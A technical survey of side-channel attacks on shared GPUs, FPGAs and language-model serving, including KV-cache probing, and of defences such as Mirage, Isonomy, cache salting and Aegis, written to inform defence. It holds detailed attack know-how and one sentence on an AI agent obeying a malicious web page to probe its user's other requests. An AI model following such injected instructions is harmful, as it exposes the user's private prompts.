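### Taking turns on a GPU

When programs share a GPU by time slicing, the length of a program's turn can reveal what it is doing. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Kim, Lim and colleagues found that a turn on three NVIDIA consumer GPUs lasts at most about 2 milliseconds. A program that finishes its work sooner gives up the rest of its turn. The attacker runs an empty loop slightly too long for one turn, so the other program gets exactly one turn before the loop finishes. If the loop takes 2.5 milliseconds alone and 3.2 milliseconds when the GPU is shared, and switching between programs accounts for about 0.2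 milliseconds of the difference, the other program's turn lasted about 0.5 milliseconds.

A long series of such measurements shows how the other program uses the GPU. The team recorded these patterns while 20 known image-recognition networks were training, and used them to teach a classifier to identify each network. The classifier's average F1 score, which combines how often its identifications are right with the share of each network's examples it finds, was 94.40%. It did almost as well when the victim trained on images that the attacker had never used. The same method was about 93% accurate at identifying which of 200 websites a browser was displaying.

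To test the effect of noise, the team ran one to three copies of an unrelated program on the same GPU. The average F1 score fell to 73.74%, but individual scores depended heavily on whether the attacker had prepared for the right amount of noise.

| Background programs | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 94.40% (average of three GPUs) |
| Same number in preparation and attack | 85.87% |
| Different number in preparation and attack | 67.67% |
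| One in preparation, three in attack (the worst case) | 50.16% |

A steady background load therefore gives little protection against an adaptive attacker, who can use NVIDIA's monitoring tool to estimate how busy the GPU is and prepare for that level. Changing the load unpredictably works better, but even then the attack's lowest accuracy was far above the roughly 5% expected from guessing among 20 networks.

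Adding dummy programs as noise would also slow the real work. If two programs both use their full turns, each gets half of the GPU's time. With three dummy programs added, each would get a fifth, and the real work would take two and a half times as long.

Kim and colleagues suggest limiting access to the GPU timing function they used, or making it less precise, but they warn that attackers may find another way to measure time. They also suggest giving every program turns of the same fixed length. Because this padding happens inside the chip, it can hide the timing difference from another tenant, which padding a response cannot do. But a program that needs only 0.5 milliseconds of a 2-millisecond turn would leave the GPU idle for three-quarters of it, which defeats much of the purpose of sharing.

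They also suggest MIG, which keeps programs in different instances from taking turns with each other. This stops the attack as long as the provider never puts two tenants in the same instance.

### A leak between MIG instances

MIG also leaks information. In *Veiled Pathways* (2024), Miao, Zhang and colleagues showed that programs in different instances can pass messages by competing for the PCIe link they share. This is less useful for spying on a model that fits in the GPU's memory, because such a model sends little over the link while answering requests.

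*Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, also USENIX Security 2026) reports a leak in the cache system, which MIG is meant to divide. The leak comes from memory barriers, instructions that make a chip finish earlier memory operations before starting later ones. On NVIDIA's H100 and H200, a barrier in one instance slows certain memory reads in all the others. The GPU also issues barriers whenever a program launches a kernel, and a language model launches thousands of kernels per answer. The slowdown was only about 0.7%, but steady enough for an attacker in another instance to track the timing of the launches.

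The team used three-second recordings to identify which of 20 language models was running, with an F1 score of 94.28%. For GPT-Neo 1.3B, they also determined the exact length of answers between 30 and 100 tokens with 97.4% accuracy. Length can help identify the task, since summarization usually takes a long input and produces a short output.

These results assume that the model handles one request at a time. If it handles several together, the attacker may see when each answer ends but can't reliably tell which request it belongs to. Other tenants' kernel launches also add noise. In a test, two background programs, each launching 3,000 kernels a second, cut the capacity of a covert channel between two instances from 1.57 to 0.77 kilobits a second. The test didn't measure how much harder it became to identify a model.

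A customer could add noise by renting a second instance and issuing barriers from it at random moments. Issuing them from the model's own instance would slow the model much more. A second instance of the same size would roughly double the bill for a customer who rents one-seventh of a GPU. Like other noise, random barriers should protect a short-lived secret, such as the length of one answer, better than the identity of the model.

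Merging kernels into fewer, longer ones weakens the signal itself and may also make the model faster. Gu and colleagues warn that this takes considerable engineering work, especially when a program relies on closed-source libraries that use many short kernels.

The attack on language models fails on the older A100 and A30, where launching a kernel doesn't issue these barriers. NVIDIA told the team that its newer Blackwell chips isolate instances more strongly, which lowers the attack's signal-to-noise ratio. It gave no details of any planned fix for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. A customer on those chips who wants to rule out this attack would have to rent the whole GPU.

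## Delaying responses in shared AI services

Remote users of a shared model service can't run programs on the chip, so they can't exploit leaks between programs on the same GPU. But they can time the responses to their own requests, and if all customers share one KV cache, those times may depend on what other customers have sent. Adding random delay seems like a natural remedy, because language models are slow enough that users wouldn't notice a few extra milliseconds.

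### What a cache hit reveals

vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for running language models, cuts each prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and stores the intermediate results for each block. It labels a block with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's text and the previous block's label. When a new prompt arrives, the engine looks up its labels in order and reuses the stored results until it reaches a label it doesn't have. Each reused block is a hit. Because every label depends on all the text before it, only prompts that begin identically can share results.

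A cache hit noticeably shortens the wait for the first token. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) ran a 7-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA A100. The first token arrived after 149.6 milliseconds when a 2,119-token prompt prefix was new, and after 32.8 milliseconds when it was cached. With a 1,447-token prefix, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds.

If the labels depend only on text, one customer's request can match text that another customer sent. An attacker can send a guess, called a probe, and a fast first token suggests that someone else recently sent the same text. Providers say they keep cached text for between five minutes and 24 hours.

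An attacker can't feasibly guess a stranger's free text this way, since a block of 16 unknown tokens has about 10<sup>83</sup> possibilities. But many business applications create prompts just by filling in a template. Addagada gives the example of a prompt for the transactions of a numbered account in a given month. Anyone who knows the template can check with a single request whether somebody has looked up a particular account. Larger blocks don't prevent this, because the attacker already knows the rest of the block.

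An attacker can probe for each text only once, because the probe puts that text in the cache. Noise should protect this kind of secret well, since the attacker has no repeated readings to average.

### The saved time reaches other requests

Sun and Xiao showed in *Where the Savings Go* (November 2026) that the attacker can get many readings from one probe. An engine works in steps. In each step it takes waiting requests in order of arrival until it reaches a token budget, which was 2,048 on the GPU they mainly used, and it starts the next step as soon as the last one ends. If a hit removes 1,024 tokens of work, every request behind it in the queue moves up by 1,024 tokens. When 16 requests were waiting behind such a hit, each got the full saving and finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

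The step budget can magnify a small saving. Suppose a probe contains a 16-token guess and 48 new tokens, and the next request has 2,000 tokens. If the guess is in the cache, the engine has 48 + 2,000 = 2,048 tokens to process, which exactly fills a step. If it isn't, there are 2,064 tokens, so the last 16 have to wait for the next step and the second request finishes a whole step later.

In a test of this effect, seven of the eight requests behind a 16-token hit shifted by 156 to 162 milliseconds, while the timing of the probe's own first token hardly changed. An attacker gained an advantage of 0.987 from the timing of the requests behind the probe, but only 0.07 from the timing of the probe's first token.

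Sun and Xiao call these extra requests listeners. A listener contains unrelated text and asks for a single token, so slowing down only the request with the hit doesn't affect it. Sun and Xiao tested an ideal version of that defence, in which the probe looks exactly like a miss. The listeners still gave an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and on SGLang, another open-source engine.

### How much random delay would hide a hit

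A service could instead add a random delay to every response, including the listeners'. Sun and Xiao proved how little this achieves when the delays are independent of each other and of what is in the cache. The attacker in their theorem sends two groups of *k* listeners, one processed a step earlier than the probe and the other a step later. If the delays follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the attacker's advantage is at least

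$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt{\sigma_e^2 + 2\sigma^2/k}}\right) - 1$$

Here *s* is the shift, the extra time by which the second group trails the first if the text was not in the cache. *σ* is the standard deviation of the added delays, and *σ<sub>e</sub>* is that of the engine's own noise over the two steps. Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

The formula comes from a simple attack in which the attacker averages the arrival times within each group and subtracts one average from the other. Averaging *k* delays reduces their variance to *σ*²/*k*, so the difference between the two averages has variance 2*σ*²/*k*, plus *σ<sub>e</sub>*² from the engine. The rest of the derivation follows the averaging law, with a halfway point *s*/2 from each level. The attacker guesses correctly with probability Φ(…), and subtracting the probability of error gives the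 advantage. Here, though, all the readings come from one burst of requests around a single probe.

Suppose the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, the shift is 155 milliseconds, *k* is 1 and the engine's own noise is negligible. The square root is √(2 × 20²), or about 28.3 milliseconds. Half the shift is 77.5 milliseconds, or 2.74 times that. Φ(2.74) is about 0.997, so the advantage is at least 0.99 with just one listener on each side.

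To reduce this lower bound to 0.1, the service would need a standard deviation of about 0.44 seconds against one listener on each side, and about 1.2 seconds against eight. It would also have to add a fixed delay to avoid negative delays, since it can't send a response before it exists. With eight listeners on each side, a typical answer would probably arrive more than two seconds late.

Sun and Xiao also measured how much delay is needed using exponential delays, which are never negative and are usually short but occasionally long. They added these to recorded timings from an idle engine and let the attacker average the timings from 8 or 16 listeners. The attacker's advantage fell to 0.1 only when the mean delay reached 9 to 16 times the shift. That meant adding an average of 0.15 seconds per response for a 256-token text, which causes a 10-millisecond shift, and 4.9 seconds for a 4,096-token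 text, which causes a 312-millisecond shift. The mean delay has to be about 38 times the shift against an attacker who compares the earliest response in each group.

The 20-millisecond figure comes from KVGov, the defence that Addagada proposes. In a simulation where a hit took 5 milliseconds and a miss took 50, this noise cut the success of one kind of attack from 100% to less than 1%. However, the simulated attacker succeeded only if its timings correlated strongly enough with an expected pattern, and noise easily weakens a correlation. With a 45-millisecond gap and 20 milliseconds of noise, even one reading gives an advantage of about 0.74. Addagada tested noise only for comparison, and KVGov mainly relies on separating customers' caches. When Sun and Xiao added the same noise to timings from a real, idle engine, the listeners' advantage stayed at 0.986 or higher for texts of 1,024 tokens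 or more, but fell to 0.67 for a 256-token text.

The theorem doesn't cover every possible delay. For instance, Sun and Xiao leave open the case where a service delays all responses by the same random amount for a while. Releasing responses only at fixed intervals doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can time a listener to become ready just after a release time if the text is not in the cache. If the text is in the cache, the listener is ready earlier and goes out one release sooner.

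### Where the queue-based attack works

The attack tests only whether a known text is in the cache, and doesn't reconstruct unknown prompts. Sun and Xiao used one GPU to replay traffic recorded from a Microsoft Azure service. When the engine ran at up to half its capacity, the advantage was at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. At three-quarters of capacity, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, mainly because other traffic had often pushed the text out of the cache before the probe arrived. At 90% or more, the attacker's requests and the normal traffic together overloaded the engine.

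The engine's settings also affect the attacker's advantage, which was at most 0.45 for a 1,024-token text on a GPU with a default step budget of 8,192 tokens. When a service spread requests over four GPUs without considering their caches, a single probe usually reached the wrong GPU and gave an advantage of only 0.02 to 0.11. Under load, each test takes a quick burst of 20 to 176 requests, so a strict limit on requests per second would force an attacker to use several accounts.

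Even a good test produces many false alarms when most guesses are wrong. Sun and Xiao saw one false alarm in 782 trials, so the true rate could be as high as 0.61%. If only one candidate text in a thousand is in the cache, as few as 14% of positive results may be correct.

These were laboratory tests. In a second paper from the same month, Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, looked for the effect on the commercial services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They sent either a very long prompt or a 64-token one, then tried to tell which from the timing of a separate request sent just afterwards. The timing of the prompt's own first token distinguished the two, with an advantage between 0.79 and 0.997. The separate request revealed nothing measurable, with upper bounds on its advantage of 0.019 to 0.037, probably because large services spread requests over many machines. The queue-based attack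 is therefore a more realistic threat to a company that serves its users from one or a few GPUs than to the biggest providers.

### Mirage

Padding needs less delay than noise if the service knows how long a miss would have taken. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) applies padding only when someone appears to be guessing. It works in the gateway, the software that passes responses from the engine to customers, and does not change the engine.

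The provider marks some prompt beginnings as sensitive, such as the instructions of a medical application. For each one, Mirage counts how many different continuations each signed-in user has recently tried. It does not delay the first continuation. If another follows soon after, Mirage starts holding that user's responses until a slow miss would have been ready. It estimates this time from the 97th percentile of recent misses, adjusted for prompt length, and adds a 20% safety margin.

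Mirage delays every token of a response by the same amount. If it delayed only the first token, the later ones would pile up and arrive in a burst that revealed the delay. Some engines first serve the requests that match the most cached text, so the order of responses would show an attacker which guess was right. To prevent this, Mirage releases simultaneous responses with the same sensitive beginning in random order.

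On a model with 14 billion weights, Mirage cut the success rate of an attack that guesses the next token of a secret from 92.4% to 0.2%. On a model with 8 billion weights, the median time to the first token for a sensitive request was 150 milliseconds in normal use and 418 milliseconds during an attack.

Mirage's main weakness is that it doesn't delay an attacker's first probe. One guess is enough to check whether somebody looked up a particular account, although, as Yan and Zhang correctly argue, it can't recover a secret with many possible values. When Sun and Xiao replayed Mirage's rules on recordings from two GPUs, the first probe gave the attacker an advantage of 0.24 for a 7,168-token text, about the same as with no defence. The delayed probes showed no detectable leak. An attacker with ten verified accounts would presumably get ten undelayed probes, since Mirage counts each user separately.

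A provider can set Mirage to delay the first probe as well. In the replay, padding every sensitive request this way would have delayed the first token by an average of 1.60 seconds.

### Isonomy

Sun and Xiao's own defence, Isonomy, aims to hide even a single membership test. By default, it treats every request as if it came from a different user, even when requests come from the same account. When a request gets a hit, Isonomy estimates when the response would have been ready without the hit and holds it until about then.

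To estimate the delay, the defence must first work out which GPU would have run the request without a cache hit. Services often send a request to the GPU that already holds its text, but without the hit the request might have joined a different queue. A defence that uses the wrong queue for its estimate can leak information. In a test where a GPU repeatedly left and rejoined the service, estimates based on the GPU that actually ran the request left the attacker an advantage of up to 0.43, while estimates based on the right queue left no detectable leak.

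Isonomy then predicts how long each step in that queue would take, mostly from the step's token count. The typical error is a little over 2 milliseconds per step. Isonomy releases the response a short, random time after the predicted finish, with the delay chosen to cover the range of recent errors. If the response isn't ready by then, Isonomy releases it as soon as it is. Requests without a hit follow the same rule. The random delay only has to hide prediction errors of some tens of milliseconds, because the padding has already removed the much larger time saving from the hit.

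Sun and Xiao compared this with simpler rules on the same recordings, using settings under which a similar share of hits (5% to 9%) arrived too late to hide.

| Rule for releasing responses | Average added delay |
|---|---|
| One target time for all requests | 1.95 s |
| A separate target for each load level | 0.83 s |
| Isonomy's prediction for each request | 0.17 s |

A single target response time has to be longer than almost every cache miss takes at the busiest time of day, so it delays everyone at quiet times. Predicting a response time for each request avoids most of that delay. Isonomy delayed cache misses by only 0.014 seconds on average.

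On eight GPUs, a probe that timed its own response had an estimated advantage of at most 0.07 with Isonomy, compared with up to 0.98 without protection. The 0.07 comes from a small sample of very long texts, and the true value could be as high as 0.175. For 7,168-token texts, which had far more data, the estimate was about zero.

Mirage and Isonomy assume similar attackers but promise different things.

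| | Mirage | Isonomy |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can do | Use one or more accounts, send requests in carefully timed batches, and time every token of their own responses | The same, even from the victim's own account |
| What the attacker wants | To reconstruct unknown text that follows a known beginning | To learn whether a given text is in the cache |
| What the defence promises | To limit the number of useful guesses | To hide the hit from the first probe onwards |
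| Is the queue-based attack within the threat model? | Its methods are, but its goal of a single membership test is not | No, because Isonomy is only for services where other customers' load is invisible |

Mirage would probably not stop the queue-based attack. The engine still skips the cached work, so requests behind a cache hit still move up the queue, and Mirage doesn't delay listeners whose text it considers public. Isonomy explicitly excludes the attack from what it defends against. Providers are supposed to run the test that Sun and Xiao ran on the commercial services, and use Isonomy only if a long prompt doesn't visibly affect other requests. A company with one or two GPUs would probably fail that test.

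### Separate caches for each account

The most dependable defence is to stop customers from sharing cached text. The engine can do this by adding a salt, a secret value that differs for each account, to the label of the first block. Every later label depends on the first, so two accounts that send identical text get different labels and never reuse each other's results. Without cache hits between accounts, neither the probe nor the listeners reveal anything about other accounts. vLLM accepts a salt with each request, and major commercial services already limit sharing to an account, organisation or workspace.

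Computing the salted label added only about a millionth of a second in Addagada's test. The main slowdown comes from losing reuse between customers, and its size depends on what they send. In Sun and Xiao's tests of Isonomy, separate caches kept 94.5% of the throughput of full sharing when customers mostly continued their own conversations, and 80.2% when they often sent the same documents as other customers. Isonomy kept about 98% in both cases.

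The slowdown also depends on load. Yan and Zhang tested 64 customers whose prompts all began with the same long, sensitive text. At 8 requests a second, separate caches made almost no difference. At 16, separate caches kept the GPU so busy recomputing that text that the first token took 1.86 seconds, compared with 0.54 seconds with full sharing and 0.61 with Mirage.

Addagada suggests preserving more reuse by adding the salt only where the private part of a prompt begins, so that all customers could share the results for an application's standard instructions. For a 2,000-token shared beginning and a 119-token private ending, Addagada estimates a first-token time of about 41 milliseconds, which would retain 93% of the time saved by full sharing. This figure is calculated, not measured, and current engines can't yet add a salt partway through a prompt. An attacker could still detect that someone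 had recently used the shared part.

Giving each account a separate cache does not protect people who share an account from each other. A reseller may send thousands of people's requests through one account, and those people can then probe each other's requests. Sun and Xiao add that an AI agent working with a user's account might read a malicious web page and follow its instructions to probe that user's other requests. A separate cache for each conversation would prevent this and might reduce reuse only slightly, because 89% of the reusable text in one of their workloads came from earlier in the same conversation.

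### Why a visible benefit is also a signal

It would be better still to let customers benefit from each other's cached text without revealing anything. Sun and Xiao proved that this is impossible. Suppose nobody within the service's rate limits can tell whether one particular account sent a text with an advantage greater than *ε*. If *m* other accounts have sent the text, then the average time that a customer gains from their having done so is at most

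$$R\,m\,\varepsilon$$

where *R* is the longest possible response time, such as the point at which requests time out.

The proof treats the customer as the attacker. Suppose the text in one other account's requests is replaced with random text of the same length. By assumption, this changes the probabilities of what the customer observes by at most *ε*, so it changes the average of a quantity between 0 and *R* by at most *Rε*. After *m* such replacements, one account at a time, nobody else has sent the original text, and the customer gains nothing from sharing. The original gain was therefore at most *mRε*.

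If *ε* is zero, a customer saves no time when other accounts have already sent the same text. If *ε* is 0.01 and requests time out after 10 seconds, the customer can save at most 0.1 seconds when one other account has sent it. If 50 accounts have sent it, the limit is 5 seconds, which hardly restricts sharing. The theorem's limit is therefore strictest for text that few people send, which is also the most likely to be private.

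A provider can still keep the electricity savings from sharing. On a single machine, it could follow the timetable it would have had without sharing and leave the GPU idle whenever it skips cached work. This doesn't let it serve more requests, and it is hard to do precisely. In one experiment that released results on a fixed schedule, allowing 2% extra time per step still left an attacker with an advantage of 0.55, because the GPU ran faster after idling.

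Isonomy's higher throughput is consistent with the theorem. The saved GPU time goes to other requests, which shortens the queue for everyone. Customers can in principle observe the shorter queue, so it must also carry a signal, and Isonomy relies on the service being large enough to make that signal too faint to detect.

Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each group of people who trust one another, supplied by whoever knows who belongs to each group. A cloud provider may see the company in the earlier example as a single account, so the company would have to send a different salt for each of its users.

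## Noise designed to mislead the attacker's model

Separate caches stop customers from probing each other's prompts, but they don't change the traces that a cloud host or a neighbouring tenant can record while a model runs. Attackers often read these traces with neural networks, which cope well with plain noise and random delays. But tiny, carefully chosen changes to the input, called adversarial perturbations, can fool a neural network. For example, such a change to a picture of a panda can make an image classifier label it a gibbon. A defender can alter a trace in the same way to mislead the attacker's network.

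Noise chosen to mislead a classifier can shift its result much further than random noise of the same size. Suppose a simple classifier takes 840 power readings, adds up half of them, subtracts the other half, and picks model A if the result is positive and model B if it is negative. Random changes of 1 W up or down in each reading mostly cancel out, and typically move the result by √840, or about 29 W. A defender who knows the classifier can choose the direction of each 1 W change so that they all push the result toward the wrong model, which moves it by 840 W, about 29 times as far.

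The benefit of this noise depends on the attacker continuing to use the classifier it was designed to mislead. An attacker who retrains on protected traces may learn to ignore the noise pattern, and one who knows the pattern can subtract it.

### Aegis

In *Protecting Confidential Virtual Machines from Hardware Performance Counter Side Channels*, Lou, Chen and colleagues present Aegis, a defence against a curious cloud host. It protects virtual machines that use AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization, a form of confidential computing. On the AMD processor they tested, the host could still read the hardware performance counters, which count events such as completed instructions and cache refills.

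The team sampled four counters every millisecond for three seconds and trained neural networks on the readings. The attack identified which of 45 websites the virtual machine was visiting with 98.57% accuracy. When the machine ran one of 30 standard neural networks, the attack got 90.5% of the layers right.

To set up Aegis, the customer first runs the program on a similar machine to see which counters leak. The AMD processor offers 1,903 countable events, but only 137 reflected what the virtual machine was doing. Aegis ranks these events by mutual information, which measures how much a reading reduces uncertainty about the secret. For example, a reading that narrows 45 equally likely websites down to 9 provides about 2.3 bits of information.

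Aegis then searches for instructions that change the leaky counters. It tries pairs in which the first instruction puts the processor in a known state, for instance by emptying a cache line, and the second triggers the event that a counter records. The search covered about 11.6 million pairs in 2.2 hours. Running 43 of them was enough to disturb all 137 counters.

While the protected program runs, Aegis runs these instructions a random number of times on the same virtual core, so the host can't count them separately. Differential privacy determines the amount of noise. A random procedure *A* satisfies *ε*-differential privacy if, for any two neighbouring inputs *x* and *x′* and any set of outputs *Z*,

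$$P(A(x)\in Z)\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P(A(x')\in Z)$$

Here *x* and *x′* are the true counts at one moment under two different secrets, and *A*(*x*) is the count the host sees. A smaller *ε* makes the two secrets harder to tell apart. Aegis draws its noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The distribution's width is Δ/*ε*, where Δ is the largest possible difference between the two counts.

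### What the privacy guarantee covers

Lou and colleagues report their main overheads for Laplace noise at *ε* = 1. At that setting, no count is more than *e*, or about 2.7, times as likely under one secret as under the other. This limits the attacker's advantage from one reading to (*e* − 1)/(*e* + 1), or about 0.46.

But the proof covers each moment separately, and the host records 3,000 moments per trace. The limits multiply, so the guarantee for a whole trace allows a ratio of *e*<sup>3000</sup>, which is too large to be a useful limit. A second version of Aegis, called *d\**, ties each noise value to earlier ones. Its guarantee covers the whole trace but weakens as two traces become less alike, so it is weak for secrets that cause very different activity.

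The software also doesn't match either proof. Extra instructions, like dummy work, can only raise a reading, so Aegis cuts off negative noise values. An attacker who sees a count of 500 can therefore rule out every secret that would have produced more than 500 without noise, which differential privacy doesn't allow.

The case for Aegis therefore rests mainly on its experiments. Aegis cut the accuracy of an attacker who had trained on unprotected traces from over 90% to about 2%, which is what guessing among 45 websites would achieve. The same amount of ordinary random noise lowered accuracy only to 32%, and matching Aegis took 4.37 times as much noise. Keeping a counter at its peak value would have taken about 18 times as much as Aegis.

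| Program and type of noise | Extra run time | Extra CPU use |
|---|---|---|
| Websites, Laplace | 3.18% | 6.92% |
| Websites, *d\** | 3.94% | 7.64% |
| Neural networks, Laplace | 4.36% | 7.87% |
| Neural networks, *d\** | 4.95% | 8.66% |

The paper's headline figures, about 3% more run time and 7% more CPU use, are for the websites. A company that runs AI models should expect slightly more overhead.

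### One pattern for many traces

Aegis calculates how much random noise to add. AIAShield also calculates the noise's pattern. *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks* (Yan, Chang and Zhang, 2023) introduces AIAShield for neural networks on FPGAs. The attacker is another tenant on the same FPGA, who measures small changes in voltage and uses a neural network to infer the model's layers from them. *AdvProtego*, by Yan, Chang and colleagues, extends the method to CPU caches and GPU memory traffic.

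The defender doesn't know the attacker's network, so they train a stand-in on traces of many known models. They record several traces of the protected model. For each reading, they calculate whether a slightly higher or lower value would increase the stand-in's error, and shift the reading in that direction. Traces of the same model vary from run to run, so the defender adds these changes up into a single pattern that works across them.

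The hardware must also be able to produce the pattern. On a GPU, the defender can run dummy kernels that read and write memory, but can't precisely control how long the real kernels take. AdvProtego therefore applies a mask that restricts its changes to the amounts of data read and written. It rounds those amounts to steps that the dummy kernels can produce, measures what each command does, and corrects its table of commands until the results match the plan. The noise program then follows the table while the model runs.

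On an FPGA, the noise comes from ring oscillators, which are loops with an odd number of inverters, circuits that turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. The loop can never settle, so it keeps switching and drawing current. AIAShield uses 32 sets of 64 oscillators. The voltage reading briefly drops too far when a set turns on and rises too far when it turns off. The effect of a setting can therefore depend on the one before it, so the calibration measures the settings in the order the defence will use them.

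The FPGA version needs 8,251 lookup tables, the small configurable circuits that provide most of an FPGA's logic. That is about a tenth as many as the AI accelerator it protects uses. Using design software, the team estimates that it draws about 0.001 W of the whole design's 1.737 W. This seems low for circuits that have to draw enough current to shift the chip's voltage.

### Reading the error rates

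AIAShield and AdvProtego measure success by the layer error rate. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the attacker's list of layers into the model's true list, divided by the length of the true list. Suppose the model has four layers and the attacker names seven, all of the wrong type. Correcting the attacker's list takes four replacements and three deletions, so the error rate is 7/4, or 175%.

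An attacker who names no layers has an error rate of exactly 100%. A rate above 100% means that the answer contains many extra layers, but the attacker may still have learned something. For example, an attacker who names all four correct layers in order, with five wrong ones mixed in, has an error rate of 125%.

In tests on an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4080 with models that classify ImageNet photographs, AdvProtego raised the error rate of the stand-in for the attacker's model from 0.1% to 156.7%. The classifiers ran 0.09% slower. Two kinds of ordinary noise, one of them modelled on Maya's random targets, produced error rates of 56% to 58%.

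| Version of AdvProtego | Layer error rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 156.7% |
| Without the mask | 76.6% |
| Without combining changes across traces | 65.6% |
| Without rounding and calibration | 17.1% |

Matching the hardware therefore matters most, because a pattern that works in theory does little if the GPU can't reproduce it. The quality of the stand-in matters too. With a poor one, whose error rate was 80.4%, the defended error rate fell to 77.9%, only moderately better than ordinary noise.

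The defender can also try to make the attacker steal a bad model. AIAShield searches for the architecture with the lowest accuracy, then calculates noise that steers the attacker towards it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the original models were 60.3% accurate on average and the stolen ones 42.9%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The architecture it chose for CIFAR-10 had just two layers, so an attacker who expected a serious commercial model would probably realise that something had gone wrong.

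### Attackers who know the defence

AdvProtego tested several ways of cleaning up protected traces. On the GPU, three filters lowered the error rate from 157% to 123%, 96% and 89%. The paper calls this a marginal improvement for the attacker, but the best filter cut the error rate by about 43%.

On the FPGA, the team tested random resizing, rounding, and training with added random noise. Rounding reduced the stolen model's loss of accuracy from 2.2 to 1.3 percentage points against the version that steers the attacker to a bad model. Rounding might work better on the GPU, where the noise was at most 1 KB of reads or writes, while a single 224 by 224 pixel colour image stored as 32-bit numbers takes up about 600 KB. An attacker who rounded the amounts to the nearest 10 KB might erase much of the noise pattern, but the team didn't report testing this.

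Neither the AIAShield team nor the AdvProtego team tested its defence against an attacker who retrained on protected traces, though both tried other attack networks. An attacker can follow the published method, calculate a noise pattern for each of many known models, record those models with the noise switched on, and train on the results.

Subtracting the pattern is harder because the pattern depends on the protected model, which the attacker doesn't know. But the defence repeats the same pattern on every run, so it adds almost no randomness. Averaging many runs gives the clean trace plus the pattern, and a retrained network might use the pattern to recognise the model.

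Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, tested retraining against another fixed defence. The defence replaces each pixel value in an input image with a nearby one that has a different number of 1 bits, because the attack estimates that number from the power draw. At the strongest setting, an attack network trained on unprotected data classified 45.5% of the images correctly, and retraining raised this to 56.5%. Four other networks gained between 1.8 and 5.6 percentage points. The defence hurt the customer more, cutting one protected model's accuracy from 72.4% to 2.4%.

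Etim and colleagues recommend drawing fresh, secret noise for every run. AIAShield's noise depends on the protected model and stays the same for all of that model's inputs, so it has much the same weakness as their own defence. They expect AIAShield to be harder to learn because they mistakenly think its noise depends on the input.

Aegis draws fresh noise, and Lou and colleagues tested it against an attacker who retrains on noisy traces. The *d\** version still worked well, while the Laplace version needed a smaller *ε* and therefore more noise. The team left this attacker out of its overhead figures because it considers the attack "nearly impossible" in practice. That seems too optimistic, since a host can install Aegis in its own virtual machine and record as many traces as it likes. The smallest *ε* with a reported overhead is 1/8, where Laplace noise added 6.43% to neural networks' run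 time and 18.29% to CPU use. The retraining tests went down to 1/256, for which the team gives no overhead figures.

Lou and colleagues also say that a host can't average the noise away because it can't make a customer repeat the same secret. This may be true of a visit to a website, but a company that serves a model runs the same architecture for every request. Lou and colleagues suggest using the same noise each time a secret recurs. Averaging would then not remove the noise, but the host could tell when a secret had recurred.

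### Training against an attacker who learns

A defender can also prepare from the start for an attacker who retrains. In *FriendlyFoe*, Nam, Pothukuchi and colleagues train a small defending network against an attacking network. The attacker keeps learning from the noisy signal, and the defender keeps learning to mislead it with as little noise as possible. In use, the defending network uses recent readings to set an average level for the next few. The system then follows random targets around that level, much as Maya does, so the noise is different on every run.

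The team then froze the defending network and trained new attackers on its output. In *Defensive ML* (2023), an earlier version of the work, these attackers guessed a secret bit correctly only 51% to 54% of the time. The defence slowed programs by 8%, compared with 17% for padding to a constant. In a test on power readings, attack accuracy was 16.8% with the defence, while the machine drew 66 W. Accuracy was 22.4% at 95 W with Maya's type of noise, and 91.7% at 48 W with no protection.

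Even with these results, the method doesn't protect a secret that never changes. If each trace gives the right bit 54% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote over about 420 traces is right 95% of the time. The tests used encryption code and ordinary processor benchmarks, so they don't show how well the method would protect an AI model on a GPU.

### A busy cloud GPU

AdvProtego's 0.09% slowdown is weak evidence of how much it would slow a fully loaded cloud GPU. The slowdown is about as small as the variation between runs. In the CPU test, the protected models appeared to run 0.05% faster, which the team attributes to chance. The GPU test also used a consumer card, the RTX 4080, and didn't include other customers' work. If a GPU has idle processors and spare memory bandwidth, dummy kernels can use them without delaying the model.

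Cloud providers try to keep their hardware busy, which leaves little spare capacity for dummy kernels. A dummy kernel that reads or writes 1 KB uses almost no bandwidth, but it takes time to launch. Suppose a language model runs 300 kernels to produce one token in 20 milliseconds, and the defence adds a 5-microsecond dummy kernel after each. If the dummy kernels can't run alongside the model, they add 1.5 milliseconds per token, or 7.5%. Larger dummy reads would be harder to remove by rounding, but they would also compete with the model for bandwidth. Decode would slow down most because it depends mainly on memory.

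The models in these tests were also much simpler than those that many cloud customers run. AIAShield's tests used random image classifiers with 2 to 16 layers, on an accelerator clocked at 10 MHz. AdvProtego's GPU tests used random image classifiers with 6 to 112 layers, and the slowdown stayed negligible for a standard image network with 152 layers. Yan and colleagues leave language models to future work, partly because most published attacks that steal architectures target image models. But other researchers have already identified language models from power readings and kernel launches.

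### Who can install it

A customer can use most of these defences without the provider's help. Aegis runs inside the customer's virtual machine. On CPUs and GPUs, AdvProtego runs as an ordinary program beside the model, and on an FPGA the customer can include the oscillators in their own design. But the version of FriendlyFoe that hides memory delays needs new hardware that reacts within nanoseconds.

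The customer still needs to know which signal the attacker reads. AdvProtego's dummy kernels disguise memory traffic, but the team didn't test whether they also hide the model from an attacker who measures power use. Each new signal needs its own recordings, stand-in model and calibration. Changing the architecture also requires a new noise pattern, but updating only the weights usually doesn't, because that barely changes the traces.

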